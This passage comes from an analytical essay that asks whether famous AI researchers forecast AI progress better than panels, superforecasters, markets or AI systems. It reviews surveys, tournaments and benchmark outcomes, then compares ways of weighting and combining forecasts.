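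AI Forecast Ledger makes the opposite mistake with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could destroy humanity. It credits him with the only hit it lists, a forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the IMO by 2025. The forecast comes from a bet with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky had put the chance at "at least 16%", while Christiano had said 8%. Yudkowsky deserves credit for being closer, but he too thought it probably wouldn't happen, and a 16% forecast would give him a Brier score of 0.71. He appears three times on Keenable's list of misses.

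The ledger's headline success rate is one in five, but it is based on only five settled forecasts, so the true rate could be anything from below 1% to about 70%. Adding more forecasts wouldn't make the sample representative because, by its own description, the site logs the "loudest" predictions, and these seldom include forecasts that most people find reasonable.

The verdict also depends heavily on which criteria the grader chooses. AI Forecast Ledger tests Hinton's prediction by whether AI has reduced the number of radiologists, although he said that AI would outperform them. The site has two AI models check its verdicts blind, and they agreed on this one, but that is little help if the criterion differs from what Hinton said. inhumain marks Altman as wrong for saying that AGI "could be" achieved by 2025, while noting that his language was equivocal.

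Obscure people are missing here, as they are from Keenable's list. Suppose ten famous researchers and a thousand obscure ones each make ten predictions, and everyone is right 60% of the time. A list of the famous researchers' failures will have 40 entries. It will omit the obscure researchers' 4,000 failures and the famous researchers' 60 successes.

One of jessicata's readers suggested writing a program to collect and grade every prediction that the hundred or so most influential people post about AI. This would remove the preference for failures and loud claims but still leave out people with few followers.

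### Kokotajlo before he was famous

In 2021 Kokotajlo, then little known outside a small community of people worried about AI, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about how AI would develop. In it he predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says a reader who missed the date might take the story for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since. OpenAI hired him in 2022.

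Kokotajlo's accuracy therefore can't have come from his fame or from seeing unreleased models at OpenAI. It may have helped make him famous, but it wasn't the only cause. The public heard of him mainly in 2024, when he broke with OpenAI and *The New York Times* covered the split. TIME also put him on its list of influential people in AI. *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, later introduced him as someone whose earlier predictions had "held up well".

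That judgment comes from people with a stake in it, including Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. A story with hundreds of details also gives an admirer many correct predictions to pick from. Many other people were writing about the future of AI in 2021, so this story could have been accurate by luck.

But Kokotajlo's forecasts since becoming famous give some evidence on whether he is still accurate. *AI 2027* has been one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, in Todd's view, with AI progressing at 65 to 90% of the pace it predicted. This is what one would expect if he became famous partly for being right. If the 2021 story had been pure luck, *AI 2027* should have been no better than anyone else's guess. The two forecasts are still weak evidence of general skill, because both rest on the same belief that AI would advance quickly.

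A slowdown would be a better test, and his current forecasts could be scored against it because his team now publishes probabilities and revises them about once a quarter. The revisions go in both directions. Kokotajlo moved his dates later during part of 2025, but early in 2026 he moved his median date for AI that can replace an AI company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

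## Surveys and tournaments that put AI experts and others on the same questions

Hinton, Musk and Kokotajlo all chose what to predict. People are easier to compare when they all answer the same questions, set by someone else, and researchers have run several surveys and tournaments of this kind on AI. On the AI questions that have resolved, experts mostly expected more progress than superforecasters and came closer to what happened. But in most of the big surprises, progress was faster than expected, so these results are better evidence of who expected fast progress than of who forecasts well. Nobody seems to have published scores broken down by fame or citations.

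### When the most-cited researchers expect human-level AI

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. One group was the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, of whom 29 replied. Their median date for a 50% chance was 2050, the same as that of the Greek AI association's members, a much less select group. With only 29 replies from the most-cited authors, the survey could easily have missed a real difference of several years. People at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) gave an earlier median date, 2040. People working on AGI also expected it sooner than others did in the public predictions that AI Impacts collected.

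Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers in 2016. According to Murphy and colleagues, respondents had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than non-respondents, and both traits were associated with expecting human-level AI sooner. They don't report how strong the association was. If it is real, eminent researchers expect human-level AI later than junior researchers do. News coverage gives the opposite impression, but it features company heads and the most worried of the famous researchers, who aren't typical of highly cited researchers.

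Any effect of prominence is probably small compared with the effect of question wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a larger survey of 2,778 researchers from October 2023. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. They gave the same chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116, 69 years later, although a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey a year before.

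These surveys show what eminent people expect, but nobody can tell whose forecasts were closest until human-level AI arrives. The 2016 respondents also gave dates for 32 narrower milestones, such as writing a high-school essay and folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked these about six years later and judged the researchers' overall record "just right". Most AI forecasts since then have had a worse record. Comparing highly cited and little-cited respondents on those milestones would come close to the test the minister needs, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

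### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the research institute where Tetlock is chief scientist gathered 169 people to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts, according to an account co-written by Hadshar. Over four months, they forecast and discussed the questions in several rounds, with rewards for accuracy and persuasive explanations. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

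Experts and practised forecasters were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups in the tournament, which could easily be chance. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the best group would beat a random member of the worst about 55% of the time. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring at about the tournament's 3rd percentile.

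The groups did differ on AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results AI later achieved. MATH contains competition math problems, MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
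| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These averages appear to be the probabilities people gave to AI doing at least as well as it did. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster should average about 50% on this measure, not 100%, because half of all outcomes should exceed the forecaster's median.

All four results depended on language models improving faster than people expected. If we treat them as a single surprise, the experts' average of 24.6% is unremarkable, and a calibrated forecaster would do as badly as the superforecasters, who averaged 9.7%, about one time in ten. Had the results been independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 24.6% or less about one time in 25, and 9.7% or less about one time in a thousand, which would be strong evidence against the superforecasters.

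The climate questions are a useful check because the forecasts erred in the opposite direction. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

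The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields. This helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology, which may be why the two groups' overall scores were so close. It also suggests that the experts did better on AI partly because they were optimistic about technology in general, and not only because they understood AI.

Individual members of both groups failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. The median forecasts seem to have been slightly better than predicting no change, but there is no evidence that they beat extending the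 trend.

The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the famous philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, so the outcome depends on his opinion. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has said so, both groups will get very poor Brier scores, 0.83 for experts and 0.98 for superforecasters. If he hasn't, both scores will be below 0.01.

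### AI Digest's survey about 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited its readers and followers to forecast how AI would develop over the following year, and 421 people did. Few of the respondents were eminent. Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the results, reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030.

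| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; a strong human scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
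| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high, so these respondents didn't share the general tendency to underestimate AI. Some had an advantage because they answered after OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%, which happened while the survey was open. People who answered before that gave much lower forecasts.

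Respondents did worse on revenue. The organisers had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even with the correct starting figure, a forecast that revenue would triple would have given only $19.2 billion.

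Respondents also estimated whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The medians' average Brier score is about 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, partly because some respondents expected OpenAI to avoid reporting bad news about its models.

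Respondents could add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and about a third did. Averaged over the seven questions in the table, 77% of the ranges contained the answer, though only 58% did on revenue. These respondents were much better calibrated than the political experts Tetlock studied. Forecasting benchmark scores a year ahead may be easier than forecasting politics, and the people who gave ranges may have been more careful than the rest. But the result shows that a group of mostly junior people can be well calibrated about AI.

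Among the better-known respondents, Ajeya Cotra came third and Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting competitions, came 14th. Cotra ranked that high despite large errors, which confirms that nearly everyone had trouble with the same questions. Epoch AI mentions these two because of their forecasting credentials, so their results fit the earlier finding that past accuracy predicts future accuracy. They are not a fair sample of well-known people, and any who did badly may have gone unmentioned.

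### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The panel run by Murphy and colleagues is the best source on the kind of person a minister would consult, because its organisers set out to recruit such people. Its members answer five or six questions about once a month. In the first three rounds, 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public took part. Ten of the 76 computer scientists were among the 200 most-cited authors in AI, and 12 of the experts were on TIME's lists of influential people in AI for 2023 or 2024.

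TIME names 100 people a year, so at least 6% of the honorees joined, compared with about 7% of everyone on the organisers' main lists. This suggests that fame didn't reduce participation much. The panel underrepresents people from the leading AI companies, who made up 18% of the invitees but 8% of the respondents. It may also attract more careful famous people, since members know the organisers will score their forecasts.

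Everyone can earn money for accuracy, but the superforecasters seem to put in more effort. They spent a median of 90 minutes on a survey, compared with 44 for the experts. In the Good Judgment Project, people who spent longer on a question were more accurate.

Several of the experts' forecasts are already out of date. In 2025, for example, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and 23% of the experts expected at least 90%. AI had reached 94% by September 2026, more than four years before that date. The public's forecast was even further off, with a median of 50%.

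The experts also underestimated AI progress in programming. In late 2025 they answered questions about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. It solved only five of 15 problems, so luck could have changed the score substantially. Earlier models had together solved three of the 15, but none had solved more than one. Even so, the 2026 forecast was at least 19 percentage points too low, because later results can only raise the best score.

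Forecasts about mathematics allow a rough comparison between the prominent experts on the panel and ordinary researchers. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences, the median date for AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. The panel's median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040, which implies a 50% chance by about 2037. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these problems in September 2026, which would make the panel's date about 11 years too late and the ordinary researchers' date about 28 years too late.

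The difference probably has little to do with prominence. The panel answered an easier question, because substantial help from AI would count, and it answered several months later, after AI had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Members of the public and superforecasters gave much the same answers as the experts.

In their written explanations, panel members who thought a solution likely often cited Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that his company was "close to solving" a Millennium Prize problem and would do so within a year and a half. One sceptic cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, who said in June that AI was very far from solving such a problem. Another dismissed "bullish predictions from corporate spokespeople with vested interests". Hassabis's deadline passed in July 2026, and OpenAI, a rival company, announced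 a solution in September. The panel members who believed Hassabis were therefore nearly right, despite his commercial interest.

This case supports the idea that inside knowledge helps with near-term questions, but it is only one case, and other panellists had good reasons for distrust. One called Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code a "fantastic dud".

### The panel's forecasts in 2026

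By spring 2026, superforecasters no longer predicted slower AI progress than experts on every question. Panellists estimated how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. This measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of 2026: 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, but METR reported one of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

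Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters also predicted an earlier date than anyone else for AI to beat them at forecasting. ForecastBench compares AI systems' accuracy with that of superforecasters in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in defending them, but the figures come from the panel.

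| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of newly approved US drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Driverless cars' share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |

The last two rows date from 2025. The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts about driverless cars are far enough apart that the result should clearly favour one group, and that result won't depend on how well language models do in exams.

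Superforecasters have also changed their minds more. Panellists rated twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a technology as important as electricity and 9 is one as important as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. The public's average barely changed. One would hope to see superforecasters update more, since the Good Judgment Project selected them partly for updating well, but the larger change also means that their first ratings were further from their final ones.

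On AGI the two groups now nearly agree. The median expert gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most of the panel would say AGI exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happens at all. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, and expected it in 2047 if it happens. To count as AGI, a system has to beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

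The expert date sounds earlier than it is because it assumes that the event happens. The median expert's answers imply only a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). The experts also gave a 75% chance by 2065 if it happens, which implies that their overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. Company heads who expect AGI within a few years therefore disagree with the panel by about three decades, though part of the gap comes from easier definitions.

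Another figure from the panel has misled readers. Murphy and colleagues report that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch post, objected that this misdescribes the results. The experts had predicted what share of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate would also have answered 23% if they expected that share of the panel to choose "rapid".

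### Scores by fame

Murphy and colleagues plan to compare the accuracy of different groups of experts as questions resolve. They have citation counts for most of their computer scientists and economists, and they know which experts are TIME honorees. But neither they nor anyone else seems to have published scores by citation count or honoree status.

When such scores appear, they are unlikely to show whether the TIME honorees forecast better or worse than the other experts. With 12 honorees and about 327 other experts, the difference between the groups' averages would have to be nearly 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant. That is more than three times the gap between the best and worst groups in the 2022 tournament. A randomly chosen honoree would have to beat (or lose to) another expert about two times in three, and none of the earlier evidence on prominence points to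 an effect that large.

Citations offer a better chance of detecting a link. They are available for about 180 of the experts outside the policy group, which is enough to detect a correlation of about 0.15. A weaker correlation, like the one of about 0.10 between fame and inaccuracy that Tetlock's figures suggest, would probably still go undetected.

The panel does already allow comparisons by professional background, though. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts, and found only 32 statistically significant differences, not many more than the 20 or so expected by chance. AI industry staff don't forecast noticeably faster progress than economists do. The extreme optimism of some company heads therefore isn't typical of the industry staff on the panel, although this is less certain because the panel has too few people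 from leading companies.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

So far, forecasters with good short-run accuracy disagree about the long run, which makes the panel's plan to judge long-run forecasters by their short-run accuracy less useful.

In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmark questions than people who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Murphy and colleagues also had earlier forecasting scores for 832 members of the public, and compared the AI forecasts of the more accurate half with those of the less accurate half. The more accurate half expected less progress on 28% of forecasts and more on 22%, with no clear difference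 on the rest.

Short-run skill may still be useful for long-run forecasting. The people who were accurate on short-run questions may include some who are right about 2050 and some who are wrong, and nobody will know which until much later. For now, the minister can't settle an argument between a famous optimist and a famous sceptic by asking which side the accurate forecasters are on.

The lack of a link between early dates and accuracy in AI Digest's survey is the most surprising of the three results, since one would expect people with early dates to do well in a year of rapid progress. They did forecast higher benchmark scores, but the 2025 results were close to the median forecast, so forecasting well above the median gave no advantage.

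### Todd's ranking of forecasters

In October 2026, Todd compared how different groups' forecasts had done over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most. AI experts had done better but still underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Company leaders were the best-known group and came closest, which at first sight suggests that more prominent people forecast more accurately.

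Todd's ranking by accuracy is almost the same as a ranking by optimism. Company leaders expected the most progress. The public expected less than the experts on most of the panel's questions, and superforecasters usually expected less than the experts where the two disagreed. When progress exceeds nearly everyone's forecasts, the most optimistic group is the most accurate unless its own forecasts are far too high. If AI had stalled in 2025, the same people with the same skills would have finished in roughly the reverse order, as the experts and superforecasters did on climate technology.

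Forecasters may underestimate AI out of habit rather than bad luck, but the evidence is mixed. According to Open Philanthropy, forecasters in an earlier tournament on the site Metaculus also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, even though the tournament offered prize money. A group that repeatedly makes the same mistake deserves less trust on similar questions. But Asterisk judged the 2016 researchers' forecasts about right overall, and AI Digest's respondents erred in both directions on benchmarks.

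AI Digest's respondents forecast benchmark results very well, though most were junior and few can have seen unreleased models. This also makes it harder to attribute the leaders' success to their position. Expecting fast progress may have been enough to forecast well.

The comparison also favored the leaders. The panel's members gave numbers in answer to fixed questions, while the leaders chose what to predict and mostly gave no probabilities. Todd's rule of thumb for the leaders allows them to be late by a factor of three. The same allowance wouldn't bring the experts' FrontierMath forecasts within range, since AI made more than five years of their expected progress in about 15 months, more than four times as fast as they expected, but it would help them on other questions. A fair comparison would apply one rule to every group and include every dated claim the leaders made.

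Todd's forecasts show how an informed person could underestimate AI progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. The advice to extend the current trend runs into the same difficulty, because people first have to decide which trend is current. Todd also says he misread benchmark scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score may be only a few doublings from a high one.

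Forecasters have a different record on AI's economic effects than on its capabilities. AI revenue grew much faster than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue would reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

One apparent underestimate may have been an overestimate. Todd reports that most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the true figure was 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues had given the panellists a starting figure of 2%, but the study it came from later revised its estimate to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the 5.7% is comparable with that midpoint, AI use grew by about 40%, while the panel had expected it to double.

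The leaders' boldest economic claims can't be checked yet. In May 2025 Amodei said AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years. The panel's median expert expects the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, well below the 6.8% that recent trends suggest. If American unemployment is still low in the middle of 2030, the experts will have forecast employment more accurately than the best-known company heads.

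## How to weight a famous researcher's forecast

The minister can't wait until 2030 to choose between a famous researcher's forecast and a panel's. The evidence so far suggests giving the famous researcher's forecast about the same weight as any other competent person's, and less weight than a panel's median or the forecasts of people whose past forecasts scored well. The minister's advisers can separately check the evidence the researcher offers, without trusting the forecast itself.

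### What each source has been tested on

| Source | Tested on | Largely untested on |
|---|---|---|
| One famous researcher | A few memorable predictions, mostly without probabilities | Almost everything else |
| Median of an expert panel | AI benchmarks, revenue and adoption, one to three years ahead | Anything after about 2030 |
| Forecasters with good scores | Hundreds of questions, mostly on politics and economics and open for a few months | Long-range questions |
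| Prediction markets | About a million questions in many fields | Thinly traded questions that resolve many years from now |
| Extending a trend | Quantities with years of data, such as computing power | Breaks in the trend, and effects on society |
| AI forecasting systems | Short-range questions like those in human tournaments | What would happen if a government changed its policy |

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. *The knowability of the future*, a preprint from Tel Aviv University, covers 1,014,122 forecasts from the markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold and the forecasting site Metaculus, according to the Israeli science site Hayadan (2026). Events with a forecast of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time, according to the abstract quoted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*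 (Tabarrok, 2026). The preprint reports good calibration even early on, when little information was available.

These averages don't show how the errors differed by field. The platforms overestimated the chances of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated them in elections. AI forecasters have mostly underestimated, so a minister who lowered every AI forecast because markets overestimate technology would probably have made the forecasts worse.

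Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a forecast is informative. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated if the event happens on 30% of days, but the forecast doesn't help anyone tell those days from the rest. Weather markets provide evidence that prices can be informative. In *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, Crosier (2026) compared Kalshi's prices for seven American cities with public forecasts. The market's typical error was about 10% smaller than that of the best public forecast, and that forecast moved four times as far towards the market as the market moved towards the forecast. But weather traders can practise on a nearly identical question every day, which nobody can do for human-level AI.

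Sarma and colleagues point out that distant questions are hard for markets because traders have to tie up their money. If savings earn 4% a year and the market pays no interest, a contract that is certain to pay a dollar in ten years is worth only about 68 cents today, so a certain event looks like it has a 68% chance. They add that people with a stake in AI companies might trade to influence others' beliefs about timelines, which is easiest when few people are trading.

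In October 2026, Polymarket favoured Bolsonaro in Brazil, where Lula won, and three days later it favoured Eisenkot in Israel, where partial results put Netanyahu ahead, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes. Two misses are weak evidence against a market, because if it gives each favourite an 80% chance, one in five should lose.

The hard part of extrapolating a trend is choosing which trend to use. Sarma and colleagues report that the length of task AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If that continues, agents will manage week-long projects by the late 2020s, but the faster recent trend would put this in late 2026 or early 2027. Models that extrapolate computing power are even more sensitive to their inputs. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model gave a median date of about 2050 for AGI, and later analyses with updated trends put it at around 2030.

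### AI forecasting systems

By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best one, built by Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several models.

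In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) gives scores on the benchmark's index, where 100 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 50. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. These correspond to Brier scores of about 0.10 for superforecasters and the best AI systems, and 0.14 for ordinary people.

The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment also objects, in *Not So Fast*, that some of the questions meant to test judgment, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered from databases. The objection seems fair, despite Good Judgment's commercial interest.

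Contests on identical questions show a similar trend. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots by an average of 20 points per question. In spring 2026 their lead was 1.25 points, which could easily be chance, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that a system from the startup Preseen came third, behind two humans, in a tournament of about fifty questions. A less specialised bot, which combined a general-purpose model with a news search, came 33rd when ranked against the 54 most active human forecasters in Metaculus's spring 2026 cup, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

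Most of the minister's questions are of a different kind, because governments want to know what would happen if they passed a law. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The institute is now testing forecasts of cause and effect on *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

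Replacing the panel with AI systems would not have protected the minister from the panel's main error, because AI systems have also underestimated AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one in September, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.90.

### Medians, scores and test questions

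The simplest way to combine forecasts is to take the median. One extreme answer can't move it far, and in a panel of a hundred, the median is the same whether the highest forecast is 90% or 100%. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median improved accuracy far more than choosing the best group did. But a median can't correct an error that most of the panel shares.

Weighting people by their past scores ought to do better than a simple average, provided the weights are roughly right. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors and one's typical error is twice the other's, so that their mean squared errors are, say, 1 and 4. The simple average of their forecasts has a mean squared error of 1.25. The best possible weights, four fifths for the better forecaster and one fifth for the worse, lower that to 0.8. If a short record leads someone to reverse the weights, the error rises to 2.6. Reversing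 the weights therefore adds 1.35 to the error, three times the 0.45 that the best weights remove, so in this example weighting helps on average only if the record identifies the better forecaster more than three times in four.

Weighting forecasters helps when they have long track records. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (2015), David Budescu and Eva Chen measured how much each of 1,233 forecasters had improved or worsened the crowd's forecasts on almost 200 current events. Dropping those who had worsened the forecasts and weighting the rest by their contribution beat an unweighted average. Markets do something similar automatically, since successful traders have more money to bet. Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026) reports that the study attributed the market's accuracy to about 3% of traders.

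Most famous researchers have no such record, but someone could build one from their public statements. Tabarrok (2026) describes an early attempt, a database called the Prediction Archive that uses AI to collect and grade tens of thousands of predictions. The database ranks people by the Wilson score, a cautious estimate of someone's success rate that penalises short records. By the usual formula, nine correct predictions out of ten count as about 60%, and 80 out of a hundred count as about 71%. Tabarrok was surprised to come first and warned that some of the "predictions" were comments on current events. The Wilson score also doesn't account for difficulty, so people can raise their scores by predicting the obvious.

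Cooke's method, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, avoids the wait for a record. Analysts have used it for risks such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear accidents. It works like this:

1. The analyst writes ten or so test questions in the experts' field. The analyst knows the answers or soon will, but the experts don't.
2. For each question, an expert gives a low, middle and high estimate, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low one and a 5% chance that it is above the high one.
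3. The analyst checks how well the answers fit those percentages. About one answer in ten should fall outside an expert's range. If five out of ten do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because a calibrated expert would do that badly less than 0.2% of the time.
4. The analyst multiplies this calibration score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, so that experts can't score well by giving uselessly wide ones.
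5. Experts below a cutoff get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to their scores.

Colson and Cooke (2017) reviewed 33 studies that used the method. They set the experts' weights using most of the test questions and checked them on the rest. On a measure that combined calibration and precision, the weighted average beat the equal-weight average in 26 of the 33 studies. The equal-weight average was better calibrated, but its ranges were so wide that it was much less informative.

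A forecasting test suits famous researchers well because it takes an afternoon and doesn't depend on what they have said in public. The questions could cover unpublished benchmark results or a company's latest revenue. A good result would justify giving a researcher's forecasts extra weight on similar questions, but it would be only weak evidence that their predicted date for human-level AI is accurate. Some famous researchers would probably refuse to take the test.

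A compromise is to give equal weight to the forecasts of a small group with good track records. In *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick ranked people by recent accuracy and averaged the forecasts of the top five. Across 90 data sets, this was safer than relying on the best individual or averaging everyone. Good forecasters usually rank near the top even when the records are noisy, and averaging five forecasts cancels much of the remaining error.

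None of these methods can score a forecast about 2060. Reciprocal scoring is meant to get around this by rewarding people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. If those others try hard and nobody knows their answers in advance, the best strategy is to work out the truth and expect them to do the same. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports that this method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. That doesn't show that reciprocal scoring improves on a simple median.

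Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people can also win by guessing near a number everyone already knows, such as the median from an earlier tournament. A famous researcher's widely quoted date could become such a number, and the panel's forecasts would then move closer to the one they were supposed to check.

### Combining 80%, 25% and 15%

Suppose a famous researcher gives an 80% chance that AI will be able to do most office jobs by 2032. A panel's median is 25%, and a group of proven forecasters says 15%. One common way to combine them is to average their log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Taking the logarithm makes odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 4 equally far from an even chance. With weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, the combined probability $p$ satisfies

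$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_i w_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The three log-odds are 1.39, −1.10 and −1.73. Their simple average is −0.48, or a probability of about 38%. Giving the researcher one fifth of the weight and the other two sources two fifths each lowers the average to −0.86, or about 30%.

| How the minister combines them | Result |
|---|---|
| Simple average of the probabilities | 40% |
| Log-odds, equal weights | 38% |
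| Log-odds, one fifth for the researcher | 30% |
| Median of the three | 25% |
| Log-odds, researcher ignored | 20% |

Even a weight of one fifth is generous for one person when the panel may have hundreds. It would be reasonable if the researcher had inside information or a good forecasting record.

Averaging log-odds gives extreme forecasts great influence, which is a serious drawback when one source is a bold public figure. If the researcher said 99.9% instead of 80%, the equally weighted result would jump from 38% to 80%, while the simple average of the probabilities would rise only from 40% to 47%. A forecast of "100%", which Musk has given, would push the log-odds result to 100% regardless of the other forecasts, while the median would stay at 25%. A minister who uses log-odds should therefore cap extreme forecasts first, or correct them using the person's record. If events to which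 the researcher gave 80% had happened only 60% of the time, replacing the 80% with 60% would lower the 30% result to 26%.

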